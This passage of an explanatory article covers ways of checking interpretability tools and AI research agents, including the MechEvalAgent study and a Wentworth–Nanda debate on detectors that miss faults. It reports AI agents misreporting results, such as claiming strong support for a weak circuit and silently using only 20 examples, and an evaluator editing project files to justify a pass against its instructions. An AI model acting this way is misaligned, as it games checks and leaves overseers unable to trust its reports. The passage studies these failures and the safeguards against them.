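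- **The score ignored how the agent reached its answer.** A lucky guess counted as much as a careful series of experiments.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled results into the real ones. Accuracy dropped substantially only when more than 70% of the results were shuffled. So the agent was using the experiments, but it could have withstood smaller amounts of shuffling either by relying on memory or by detecting the pattern despite the noise.

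They also propose a check that needs no human answers. If two components do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. The size of the change serves as a distance between the components, and a good grouping puts components close to others in their own group. The score for each component is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is its average distance to the rest of its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. The best possible score is 1. Across five tasks, random groupings averaged −0.28 to −0.18, the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07, and the human experts' scored 0.02 to 0.21.

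This is a metamorphic relation for interpretability research, and like others, it misses some faults. For example, exchanging the weights would not reveal a wrong description of a correct group. It is also unclear whether the experts scored low because their groupings were poor or because the measure is rough.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked the research process in *The Story is Not the Science*. Their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, reads a study's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether the findings hold for new data or models. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. In one project, an agent reported strong support for a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, an agent calculated its main result from the first 20 examples without saying so.

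Human experts who used the same checklist agreed with the evaluator on more than 80% of items. Agreement fell to about 45% when the evaluator could not run the code. The evaluator found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and reported 51 that the experts had missed.

A rough estimate is that the experts and the evaluator both missed about 15 failures. If the evaluator found 77% of all failures, as it did of those the experts found, its total of 118 implies about 153 overall, and the two together found 138. The true number missed would be higher if the same failures are hard for people and software to notice. It would be lower if some of the 51 were false alarms, which is possible because the evaluator ran three times and one report was enough to count as a failure. The experts rated its reports highly, but they also wrote the study, and only one of them reviewed each project.

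In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. Both safeguards are ordinary software and don't depend on the evaluator's judgement. Even so, a successful reproduction shows only that an experiment gives the same result again, so a mistaken interpretation of an activation can still be reproducible.

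### What a tool that misses faults is worth

None of these methods can show that a tool finds every behaviour. A tool that misses 5% of planted behaviours would still find all 60 in a test of 60 about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The test also covers only behaviours that resemble the planted ones.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth considers this a severe limitation. Wentworth argues that most of an interpretability technique's value for alignment comes from a guarantee that nothing was missed. On this view, checking only part of a model does little to make alignment easier, because developers can't safely optimise against a partial check, even mildly, by trying new designs until one shows no visible problems.

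Suppose a developer screens 100 designs, 90 of them flawed, with a tool that detects 90% of the flawed ones and raises no false alarms. The tool rejects 81 designs and passes 19, of which 9 are flawed. A developer who picks one of those 19 at random has about a 47% chance of choosing a flawed design. A detector becomes weaker evidence once developers use it to select or train models, because the faults that survive are the ones it misses.

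Nanda sees interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards and would use such a tool to raise the chance of catching a misaligned model and to make deception riskier for it. In the example, the tool reduced the share of flawed designs from 90% to 47%. A second check that also catches 90% of flaws would reduce it to about 8% if its errors were independent of the tool's. If the second check missed the same nine flawed designs, the share would stay at 47%.

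Each argument is sound for a different use of a tool. A developer who redesigns a model until the tool flags nothing faces the problem Wentworth describes, and an error rate measured beforehand no longer applies. Nanda's argument holds for a developer who tests a finished model with several checks, to the extent that the checks make different errors. The experiments on shared error suggest that reading activations adds some independent information, though usually much less than in this example.
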